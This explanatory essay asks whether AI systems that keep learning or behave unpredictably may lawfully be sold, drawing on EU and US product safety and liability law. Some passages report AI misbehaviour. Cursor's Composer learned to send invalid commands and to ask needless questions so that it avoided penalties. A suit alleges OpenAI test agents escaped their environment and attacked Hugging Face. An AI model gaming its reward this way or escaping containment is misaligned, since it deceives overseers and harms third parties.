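# May AI systems whose development cannot be controlled be placed on the market?

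## What does it mean that an AI system's development cannot be controlled?

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) under much the same kind of law as toys, lifts and machine tools, and that law requires the main safety check before the sale. KAN is a German commission that represents workplace safety in the writing of technical standards. Its paper *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* says that the maker first designs out hazards where it can, then adds protective equipment against those that remain, and finally tells users about any risk left. This assumes the maker can assess what the product will do. That is harder to assume for some AI systems, and lawmakers differ on whether companies may sell them at all or only try them out within limits.

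People who call an AI system's development uncontrollable may be making any of three complaints. The first is that the system keeps learning after release, so the version in use is no longer the one that was checked. The second is that it behaves in ways its maker never specified and could not fully predict, which can happen even if the system never changes after sale. The third is that no public body can inspect, limit or stop its development, or recall the result. A product can have one of these traits without the others. For example, a hospital program that retrains itself may be fully open to public inspectors, and a chatbot developed in secret may never change once it is on sale.

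### How a model is trained and what can change it later

An AI model is in essence a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input (a question, an X-ray) into an output. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. A program feeds examples through the model in batches, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. IBM's *What is continual learning?* describes a traditional routine in which the whole dataset passes through the model several times before developers test it and put it to use. Chatbots then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule called the reward rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

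The developer chooses the examples and the reward, and the system learns its behaviour from them. In *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, the German jurist Zech (2020) describes this as training instead of programming and draws the legal conclusion that the more a system's conduct depends on what it has learned, the less the programmer controls the risk.

Developers normally stop a model's learning before they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing keeps the weights fixed, so evaluators test the same model that users later get. It also avoids catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to overwrite old learning with new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes some evidence that the problem is worse in larger language models.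 Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so a model could forget that too.

An AI product can change after its sale in several ways:

- **Memory.** Software outside the model stores notes about past sessions and feeds them back in with the next question. As Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, points out, the model itself remembers nothing between conversations.
- **Instructions.** The maker, or the system itself, rewrites the standing text that tells the model how to behave.
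- **Updates.** The maker trains a new version, tests it and swaps it in. A cheaper variant leaves the base model frozen and trains a small set of extra weights on top, which customers of Google's Vertex AI platform can do for themselves.
- **Learning after release.** The maker does not freeze the model, and data from use alter its weights without a new release.

The difference between memory and weights matters when something goes wrong, because an operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses. Still, a rule that covered only weights would leave a large gap, since a frozen model with two years of accumulated notes may treat a user quite differently from how it behaved during evaluation.

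### Systems that learn after release

A hospital program that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans might retrain every night on the corrections radiologists made that day. A year after approval, its weights will have changed 365 times from the version the regulator examined. If the doctors on one busy ward tend to dismiss faint findings, the program may stop reporting them to anyone.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a similar system, NeoMedSys. Radiologists use this platform to send new scans to a labelling tool and correct the labels and outlines, and the corrected cases are used for near-real-time retraining. People select and correct the material there, and the guide advises against unsupervised retraining in health care. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (2026) distinguishes continuous learning from periodic retraining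 that the maker releases under controlled governance. Nightly retraining could be either, depending on whether anyone tests the new version before the morning shift.

In 2026, very few commercial language models or medical devices learn after release. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, found that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and in late October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as largely static once deployed. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026) reports that most medical AI in use is effectively locked, and *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's device regulator requires it to be. Gradient Flow, in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, counts more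 than 20 startups working on learning after deployment, but expects memory and revised instructions to spread well before routine changes to weights.

The clearest exception is Cursor, which sells AI tools for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor's Composer model learns from customers. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got markedly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. For its smaller Tab model, which suggests the next edit, Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and gather the data for the next training step.

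Strictly speaking, this is a rapid series of releases, since the company tests each version and leaves it unchanged until the next one replaces it. The distinction would make little difference to an outside inspector, because at Composer's top speed, a version would be more than thirty releases old by the end of a week-long test.

The Composer team also saw the model develop unwanted habits. At first, the team discarded every training example in which the model sent an invalid command to one of its tools. An invalid command therefore let the model avoid a penalty on a hard task, and it learned to send them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The company caught this second habit through monitoring and changed the reward.

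Research has gone further than the products on the market. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers. The model edited its weights without a training run and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on previously unseen problems. Over eight consecutive sessions, its accuracy only rose.

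The remedy for AI systems that keep learning after release is to limit how much they can change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a maximum distance between the current model and the tested one, and evaluating the model again whenever it exceeds that distance. It also suggests logging what the system learned and separating the parts that may learn from those that must stay fixed. None of these measures is mature. Constant retesting is also flawed, because a model that learns from all its inputs will learn from the tests too. US law already has a simpler version for medical devices, a change plan approved in advance. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes this plan as a document stating what the maker will modify and how it will assess each modification. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization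 among AI-enabled devices* that most makers of AI devices do not use one.

Learning after release is also the easiest of the three problems to avoid, since the maker can switch it off. Zech counts the end of the learning process among the trainer's decisions.

### Frozen models that behave in unforeseen ways

Switching an AI system off does not undo behaviour that training has already produced. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's chatbot models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unnecessarily in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch, and that OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality whose training had accidentally rewarded creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, and a feedback loop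 in training spread the habit to other modes.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and that it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

A reward for a seldom-used feature changed a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The resulting goblin habit hurt nobody, but a harmful habit could spread the same way, and that should worry regulators. Limits on change after release would not have helped, because the habit was already in each model's weights when it went on sale. Testing does help, since OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 as soon as they began to test it.

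Testers can only find behaviour they happen to provoke, though, and the possible inputs to a chatbot are practically endless. When the EU's AI law was still a proposal, KAN wrote that designers of complex learning systems could not satisfactorily explain a system's behaviour even after the event. The goblin inquiry shows that they sometimes can, months later. For safety functions, KAN looks to a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering, in which the maker gathers strong circumstantial evidence that a system is safe and accepts that this falls short of proof.

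### Development that outsiders cannot inspect or stop

In the remaining case, the developer may have excellent control of the system, but nobody else does. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside groups could test its models during training as well as shortly before launch, but according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026), it named no partner and set no terms of access. This sort of inspection depends on an invitation that the developer can withdraw. The fitting remedy is to give inspectors a right of access and, if they are to do more than observe, the power to halt the work. People disagree about whether the makers of the most capable models should also need permission to release them.

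Open weights raise a different difficulty. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download cannot then recall or restrict every copy. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model of 816 billion parameters that, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Anyone who downloads such a model can also retrain it and sell the result. Cursor built its Composer models on open weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, though *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor is now training its own from scratch. Giving inspectors access to an open-weight model therefore helps only if they get it before the weights are published.

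### What counts as placing a system on the market

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 ties most of its duties to the moment a system is first supplied or used, and its terms are useful outside Europe too. *Placing on the market* is the first supply of a system in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, whether paid or free, so publishing open weights can count. *Putting into service* is supply for first use directly to the organisation that will use the system, or first use by the maker itself. A hospital that builds its own scan reader and never sells it still puts it into service. The *provider* is the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

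Before that moment, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. A system is high-risk if the Act subjects it to special requirements because of its use or the product it is part of. In most cases the provider does the assessment itself, but in some it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. A company that trains a powerful model but neither supplies nor uses it has not placed anything on the market, whatever risks the model poses.

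### Between a ban and free sale

A regulator who is unsure about a product can first let the firm try it in a *regulatory sandbox*, a time-limited scheme in which the firm develops or tests the product under the regulator's supervision. A sandbox can offer testing in realistic conditions, legal guidance, and relief from rules that would otherwise apply. The idea comes from finance, where the central bank of the Philippines let two telephone companies pilot mobile money under relaxed rules in 2004. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first scheme under the name "regulatory sandbox" in 2016.

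Many schemes serve only one or two of these purposes. France's data protection authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because it gives advice and cannot lift any legal duty. Advice is of limited help with a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. It may tell the firm what the law demands, but the firm needs a trial to get evidence about the system and relief from rules to do something otherwise forbidden.

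Sandboxes are in the middle of the range of legal options, ordered by strictness. The strictest option is to ban a kind of system outright. A milder rule bans only the problematic trait, for instance by requiring a frozen model. Under case-by-case permission, which is less strict again, an authority can limit its authorisation to a certain place, number of vehicles, group of users or period. Conformity assessment by a notified body is looser, and assessment by the provider alone is looser still. The loosest option lets anyone sell and leaves the courts to deal with the damage afterwards.

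Where a rule should sit on this scale depends on which complaint it is meant to address. A ban on learning after release would remove few language models or medical devices from sale today, because few of them learn after release. A ban on every system whose behaviour its maker cannot fully predict would remove nearly all chatbots and much of the medical software that hospitals already use. A ban on sale, however strict, would not affect a model that its developer keeps in the laboratory.

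## Is a maker at fault for selling a machine whose behaviour it cannot predict?

People usually hold someone responsible only for what that person could control. Few would blame a driver whose well-kept brakes failed without warning, and a company that sells a system it cannot predict seems to have a similar excuse. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this excuse creates a general problem for law and morals.

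Matthias argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine divides responsibility between maker and user. The manual describes what the machine will do, and a user who then operates the machine accepts the consequences. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to do that.

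A machine that learns in use upsets this division, since neither side knows beforehand what it will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, which costs a lot of money. The building's owner gave no wrong command, and the maker chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly. The fault lay in what the lift had learned since. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

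Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to be justly held responsible for it. Society can give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. He considers giving them up unrealistic, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for machines with fixed programs.

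That last claim looks weaker in 2026, when most AI products use frozen models. His point about neural networks has held up better. Makers cannot directly read what a network has learned and must infer it from how it responds to test inputs, even if the network has stopped learning.

The argument's main weakness is that it concerns single events, while a maker decides whether to sell a whole product. The lift company cannot know that its lift will strand the executive on a particular morning, but it may know fairly well how often its lifts strand someone. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they cannot guarantee that no error will occur. But an error rate is what a careful maker needs when deciding whether to sell, and drug companies routinely make decisions on that basis. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such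 lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

### The tiger argument

*If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) examines how criminal law, mainly German, treats the decision to sell such machines, with self-driving cars as its main example. It first rules out punishing the car, which cannot understand punishment, leaving the people who make, program or use it. Under German law, a person is guilty of negligence if they could have foreseen the harm they caused and did not take the care needed to prevent it.

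If a self-driving car learns, its maker knows that the car will sometimes act in ways nobody foresaw. This seems to imply either that the maker is never liable, because the car acted on its own, or that the maker is always liable, because it could foresee that the car would do some kind of harm.

Gless and her co-authors reject the conclusion that a maker is not at fault if it cannot predict its machine's behaviour. They compare the maker to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The tiger kills people in the street, and the manager pleads that nobody can control a wild animal. The plea fails because the tiger's unpredictability was the reason to keep it locked up. The manager did not need to know whom the tiger would attack, or where, to be at fault. Excusing the maker would also leave nobody answerable for a death caused by a driverless car.

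I find no good reply to this argument for machines with a narrow job. The maker of a car that drives unpredictably knows it will hit things. The comparison with tigers is less exact for a general chatbot, because everyone knows what tigers do to people, whereas a chatbot may cause a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Its maker can foresee only that something will go wrong, and so has little idea what precautions to take.

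Taken alone, the tiger argument would also forbid far too much. If everyone who can foresee harm must refrain from acting, nobody may sell a self-driving car, since testing cannot eliminate the risk. Nobody could sell an ordinary car either. Gless and colleagues point out that 3,377 people died in traffic accidents in Germany in 2014, mostly through human error.

### Permitted risk

Lawyers deal with this through the idea of *permitted risk* (in German, *erlaubtes Risiko*). Creating a known danger is not wrongful if society accepts it for its benefits and the person who creates it takes reasonable precautions. Driving is the standard example, because traffic foreseeably kills people every year, yet a careful driver does nothing wrong by driving.

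Gless and colleagues would extend similar tolerance to self-driving cars. If these cars reduce accidents and let elderly and disabled people travel, it seems unfair to put all criminal responsibility for accidents on their makers. Makers would also soon stop selling the cars if they risked punishment however careful they were. Gless and colleagues therefore propose relaxing the rule against exposing others to a risk one cannot control, and holding makers to duties they can fulfil.

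Before the sale, the maker must meet current scientific and technical standards and test the product extensively, including how it learns. After the sale, it must monitor customer feedback and respond immediately to reports of harm. If a car occasionally malfunctions for no known reason, the maker must look for the cause. It may need to warn users or recall cars for repair, and if reprogramming does not solve the problem, it must take the car off the market. A maker that neglects these duties can be guilty of negligent or even intentional injury, even though the sale itself was lawful.

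American law is less consistent about makers' duties after a sale. More than thirty states have adopted some version of these duties, such as warning customers, but courts have repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update products they have already sold. This is a serious gap for software, because an update is often the obvious way to fix a defect.

If the maker has fulfilled these duties and the car still injures someone, the injured person is the victim of a risk that society accepted, and nobody has committed a crime. Society has therefore accepted a smaller version of Matthias's gap.

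According to the 2016 paper, it was too early to treat robots as a normal hazard of life, like a falling tree, but self-driving cars could be expected to become one once they were an everyday part of traffic. Treating makers more leniently on this basis is worrying, because a product can become common without becoming safe, and a company should not owe less care merely because it has sold more cars.

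### What if nobody has shown the benefit?

The case for tolerance depends on self-driving cars reducing accidents, and for a new product there may be no figures to show this. Gless and colleagues want the standard of care to depend on a robot's social benefit relative to its potential for harm, with stricter standards for things like toys. They do not say who must prove the benefit or how good the proof must be, and they leave it to each society to decide which risks it will excuse.

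A talking doll that learns from a child's conversation offers so little benefit that hardly any serious risk would be worth taking. The hospital program that retrains every night on doctors' corrections is a harder case. It may do a great deal of good, but a frozen version that no longer learns would do much of the same good. Only the improvement over the frozen version can justify the risk of nightly learning, and the maker may have no evidence of any improvement. General claims about what AI can do for medicine are not evidence of it.

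The hardest case is a product that might save many lives, but whose value nobody can measure until people use it. Requiring proof first would keep the product from ever reaching anyone, while accepting the maker's promises would let every optimistic company use permitted risk as an excuse. The sensible solution is to start with a small trial and expose more people as the evidence grows, though whether that is fair to the people in the trial is a separate question.

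A company also cannot accept a risk on society's behalf. Public authorities made cars a permitted risk through traffic laws, driving tests and compulsory insurance.

### Paying without blame

Permitted risk settles only whether the maker deserves punishment. A court can still order a maker to pay the hospital bill without finding it guilty of anything. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, provides for this. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states have until the same date to write the new rules into national law, and some will be late. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had yet to put a bill before parliament.

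The directive expressly counts software as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data. Only individuals have this right to compensation, so a company would have to rely on other law if an AI system wrecked its servers.

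A product is *defective* if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, so a maker cannot treat later learning as separate from the product it sold. If a household robot learns to take corners at a dangerous speed, its ability to learn this may itself be the defect.

Under the old directive a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. The European Union has kept this defence but withdrawn it for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates, as long as these are within the maker's control. A maker has control if it carries out or consents to changes in the product, or even if it is only able to supply updates. Most AI products that run on the maker's own servers would meet that test for as long as they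 are in use.

A business that substantially modifies a system outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer and can take over the liability. This could apply to a company that downloads an open-weight model, retrains it for another purpose and sells the result.

The new rules also make it easier to prove a case against the maker of a system that nobody fully understands. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

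### Defects that nobody could have found

The maker of an unpredictable system can also avoid liability under the *development risks defence* by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the debate over this defence to thalidomide, a drug that a German company sold from 1957 without clinical trials. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations. A draft European directive of 1976 would have made manufacturers pay even for undiscoverable defects, but in 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting manufacturers from liability for them. The directive of 1985 included this exemption as a defence but let each country drop it. Spain did so for food and medicines, and France and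 Germany made exceptions for products such as blood and pharmaceuticals.

The defence that nobody could have discovered a flaw is narrower than it sounds. In 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the particular maker knew, so a small firm cannot excuse itself by saying it never read the research. The new directive also refers to the period in which the product remains within the maker's control. If, a year after the sale, researchers publish a way to find the flaw, a maker that still controls the product will struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered it.

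Izquierdo Grau thinks the defence should not cover an AI system that does something nobody foresaw. Everyone knows that such systems can behave unpredictably, so he regards unpredictability as a known risk of the product, and the defence exists for unknown risks. This is the earlier tiger argument applied to compensation.

I mostly agree, but the directive's wording gives the maker an argument. The maker must show that nobody could have discovered *the defectiveness*, and knowing that a model has some hidden flaws doesn't mean anyone could have found this one. A chatbot maker could say that the possible inputs are endless and that no known method would have turned up the fatal one. The claimant could answer that selling a product with endless untested inputs for a dangerous purpose was itself the defect, and that anyone could have seen it. Courts will have to choose between these descriptions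 of the defect.

Results may still differ between EU countries, because member states can keep their existing exceptions to the defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new exceptions, but only for specific categories of product, in the public interest and no more broadly than necessary. A country could therefore deny the defence to makers of, say, medical AI that learns after release.

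### The case for strict liability

Under *strict liability*, the person who creates a risk must pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless and the product had no defect. German law already applies this rule to cars. The keeper of a car generally has to pay for injuries the car causes, even if the driver did nothing wrong, and must carry insurance.

Zech, the jurist who described machine learning as training instead of programming, favours strict liability for the risks of such systems. He argues that a court deciding whether a maker was careful needs some idea of what proper care would have been, and with a new kind of learning system nobody may know. Under strict liability, the court does not have to answer that question. The maker also has a reason to study the risks, and to consider whether to sell the product at all and to how many people. A fault rule gives it little reason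 to do so, because a maker that has taken the expected precautions pays nothing however many units it sells.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it deters useful products. Gless and colleagues raise it about criminal liability, where it is most persuasive because a manager cannot insure against prison. A company can insure against paying damages and add the premium to the price, but some products would then be too expensive to sell, and a few of these might have saved lives.

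A made-up example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose a company sells 10,000 units of a driver-assistance system, which together prevent 100 injuries a year and cause 20 others. If each injury costs €50,000, the system prevents €5 million of harm a year and causes €1 million.

Suppose also that the 20 injuries arose in different ways. Five followed complaints that the company ignored. Three came from a flaw that the most advanced tests would have revealed, although the company's own tests were reasonable. Four came from a flaw that no existing method could have found. The other eight were accidents that would have happened even with a system as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

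| Rule | Injuries the maker pays for | Cost to the maker | Cost left with the injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | 5 | €250,000 | €750,000 |
| Defect liability with the development risks defence | 8 | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| Defect liability without that defence | 12 | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| Strict liability | 20 | €1,000,000 | €0 |

In practice the victims' health insurers or the state would bear part of the last column. The table leaves out the 100 prevented injuries because none of these rules lets the maker subtract them from what it owes. They could still affect whether a court finds a defect. Izquierdo Grau discusses a proposal to call a design defective only if another design could have reduced the harm at reasonable cost. If the only alternative caused no new injuries but prevented just 60, it would leave more people hurt overall. A court using this test might well find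 no defect, and the 12 people who could otherwise have claimed for one would get nothing on that ground.

Strict liability would cost the company €1 million, or €100 per unit. The average benefit is €500 per unit, so if the product mainly protects its buyers, they should be willing to pay the extra €100. If it mainly protects pedestrians, the objection about deterrence is much stronger, because buyers would be paying €100 more for other people's safety, and a product that spares 80 people a year from injury might fail. A government that wanted the product could subsidise it or pay some of the claims from a public fund.

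If the same system caused 120 injuries, with all else equal, strict liability would add €600 to the price of each unit. That is more than the whole benefit, so well-informed buyers would refuse to buy it. Under a fault rule, a careful maker could go on selling this harmful product at a profit. I think this is the best argument for strict liability where nobody has yet shown a product's benefit. The maker has to risk its own money on its estimate, and no regulator needs to know the true figures beforehand.

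Strict liability works only if the maker can pay. A start-up that might cause €500 million of harm but owns €2 million can lose little more than that, so strict liability would have to come with compulsory insurance. Victims also still have to show that the system caused their injury. Accident statistics in the example would show only that 80 fewer people were hurt, not which of the remaining injuries the system caused.

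European politicians still disagree about whether AI needs further liability rules. The Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

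Both arguments overlook that the Product Liability Directive already treats AI much like the charger, at least when the AI injures a person or damages private property. The AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives an injured person no claim to damages. Van Sparrentak's proposal would add liability for testing and development. Under the directive, a maker is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a company whose model escapes from a laboratory test could try to use that defence.

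### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a test in July in which its AI agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, and that it tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight or the safeguards it builds into its public products.

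This is close to the case of the zoo manager, except that OpenAI meant to keep the cage shut. The state argues that a breakout of some kind was likely, and it does not need to show that anyone could have predicted an attack on this company in this week. The number of earlier incidents will matter to that argument. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Incidents before July would support the claim that a breakout was foreseeable, while later ones would bear more on whether the company learned from the attack.

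OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it can hardly claim that the problem surprised it.

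The suit centres on models under test, so it will not settle whether a company may sell an unpredictable system. California relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares, rather than on product liability. It asks the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

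Florida's June 2026 lawsuit bears more directly on the question of sale because it concerns ChatGPT as the public uses it. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the state brings ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and cites the death by suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked extensively with the chatbot.

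## Does product safety law allow the sale of systems that keep learning?

Product safety law decides what a company may sell, while liability law decides who pays after an accident. European and American rules for products that can injure people mostly allow a company to sell a system that keeps learning if the company limits the learning before the sale and shows that the system stays safe within those limits. None of the rules for medical devices, machinery or aircraft allows unlimited learning, and aviation so far has no way to approve systems that learn in operation.

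Suppose a company makes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can often treat if they catch it early. Every hour, the alarm checks the pulse, temperature, blood pressure and blood tests of each patient on a ward, and it alerts a nurse when it estimates a high risk. The company tested it on the records of 20,000 past admissions, including 1,000 in which the patient developed sepsis. The alarm caught 820 of the sepsis cases in time (82 percent) and gave false alarms in 1,900 of the other 19,000 admissions (10 percent), so about three in ten alarms were correct.

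The company could sell this alarm in three versions. The frozen version never changes. The bounded version retrains every three months and installs the result automatically, but only within limits the company set before the sale. The unrestricted version retrains every night on its hospital's records, and the next morning it uses whatever it has learned.

The limits for the bounded version might look like this:

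- Only the model's weights may change. The alarm keeps reading the same measurements and covers only adults on general wards.
- Eight hospitals supply the records of about 40,000 admissions each quarter, half for training and half for testing. Doctors decide which of these patients had sepsis.
- The test must include at least 1,000 sepsis cases. The new version must catch at least 82 percent of them and give false alarms for at most 12 percent of the other patients. It must also catch at least 75 percent of cases among women, among men and in each age group.
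- The new version runs silently beside the old one for two weeks before it takes over, and a hospital can restore the old one within an hour.

The number of test cases matters as much as the pass mark. If a version catches 82 percent of 1,000 cases, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least 80 percent. With the same score on only 250 cases, it could be that confident only of a rate of at least 78 percent. The unrestricted version retrains every night, but a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year sees about three new sepsis cases a day, too few to tell whether the last retraining made the alarm better or worse.

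Machinery and aviation law would not cover a hospital alarm, so the last two rows of the table show hypothetical uses of the same three designs in a camera that stops a robot arm and in an engine warning for pilots.

| Rules | Frozen | Bounded updates | Unrestricted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, after assessment | Yes, with no new assessment for updates within the limits | Not in practice |
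| European notified bodies for medical devices | Yes, after assessment | Possibly, case by case | No |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Yes, after review | Yes, with a change plan approved in advance | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, though lawyers dispute who must assess it | Yes, after outside assessment | No |
| EU aviation rules | Yes, after approval | Only with approval for each update | No |

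### The AI Act lets a maker fix changes in advance

The alarm counts as high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires its maker to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of a feedback loop, in which biased outputs shape the system's later inputs.

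The sepsis alarm could easily develop a feedback loop. Suppose that 300 of the 820 patients it catches receive antibiotics so early that they never develop full sepsis. The hospital's records will then show 300 false alarms. An alarm that retrains on those records will learn from its own successes to stop flagging similar patients, who will then get their antibiotics too late. In the bounded version, doctors review the cases, which reduces this danger, although even they cannot always tell whether a treated patient would have become seriously ill.

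Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, sets out the definition. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change, such as a hospital, takes over the provider's duties.

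The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to such a system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

Nobody can specify next year's weights now, because they depend on data from future patients. A maker can therefore determine in advance only the limits of a change and the procedure for making it. CERRE reads the exception similarly and concludes that learned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The bounded alarm fits this reading well.

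The maker of the unrestricted alarm might try to use the exception by declaring that the model may change in any way. The maker would then have to show that the alarm meets the Act's accuracy requirements whatever it learns, which is impossible. Without the exception, the maker would need a new assessment before the morning shift whenever a night's retraining affected compliance.

One weakness of the exception is that the maker proposes the limits. CERRE calls their breadth a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment spares the maker later ones. A notified body would examine the alarm's limits before the sale, but for most other high-risk uses the provider assesses its own system. A company could therefore set generous limits for a recruitment system that retrains on each year's applications, and no outsider would have to examine them before the sale.

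The AI Act controls learning after release only in products it classes as high-risk. A general chatbot has no first conformity assessment under Article 43, so there is nothing to compare its later versions with. A company could therefore sell one that learned from every conversation without first setting any limits under that article. Cursor's programming model, which can change every five hours, would not need a new assessment either.

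### The dates moved, and old designs can stay

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became law in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or part of one. The sepsis alarm falls under the later date, and until then only medical device law governs it.

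The amendment also protects designs already on sale. If the company lawfully sells one alarm before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This gives makers a reason not to improve their products. A company keeps its exemption for a frozen alarm by leaving the alarm alone, but may lose it by fixing the alarm's faults. The amendment leaves open whether changes that the bounded and unrestricted versions learn by themselves count as changes of design. A court could reasonably hold that the design includes the limits on learning, so only learning beyond them would end the exemption.

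### European notified bodies are more cautious

The alarm's maker must comply with both the AI Act and medical device law, which requires a notified body to approve changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. The same notified body can check compliance with both laws in one assessment.

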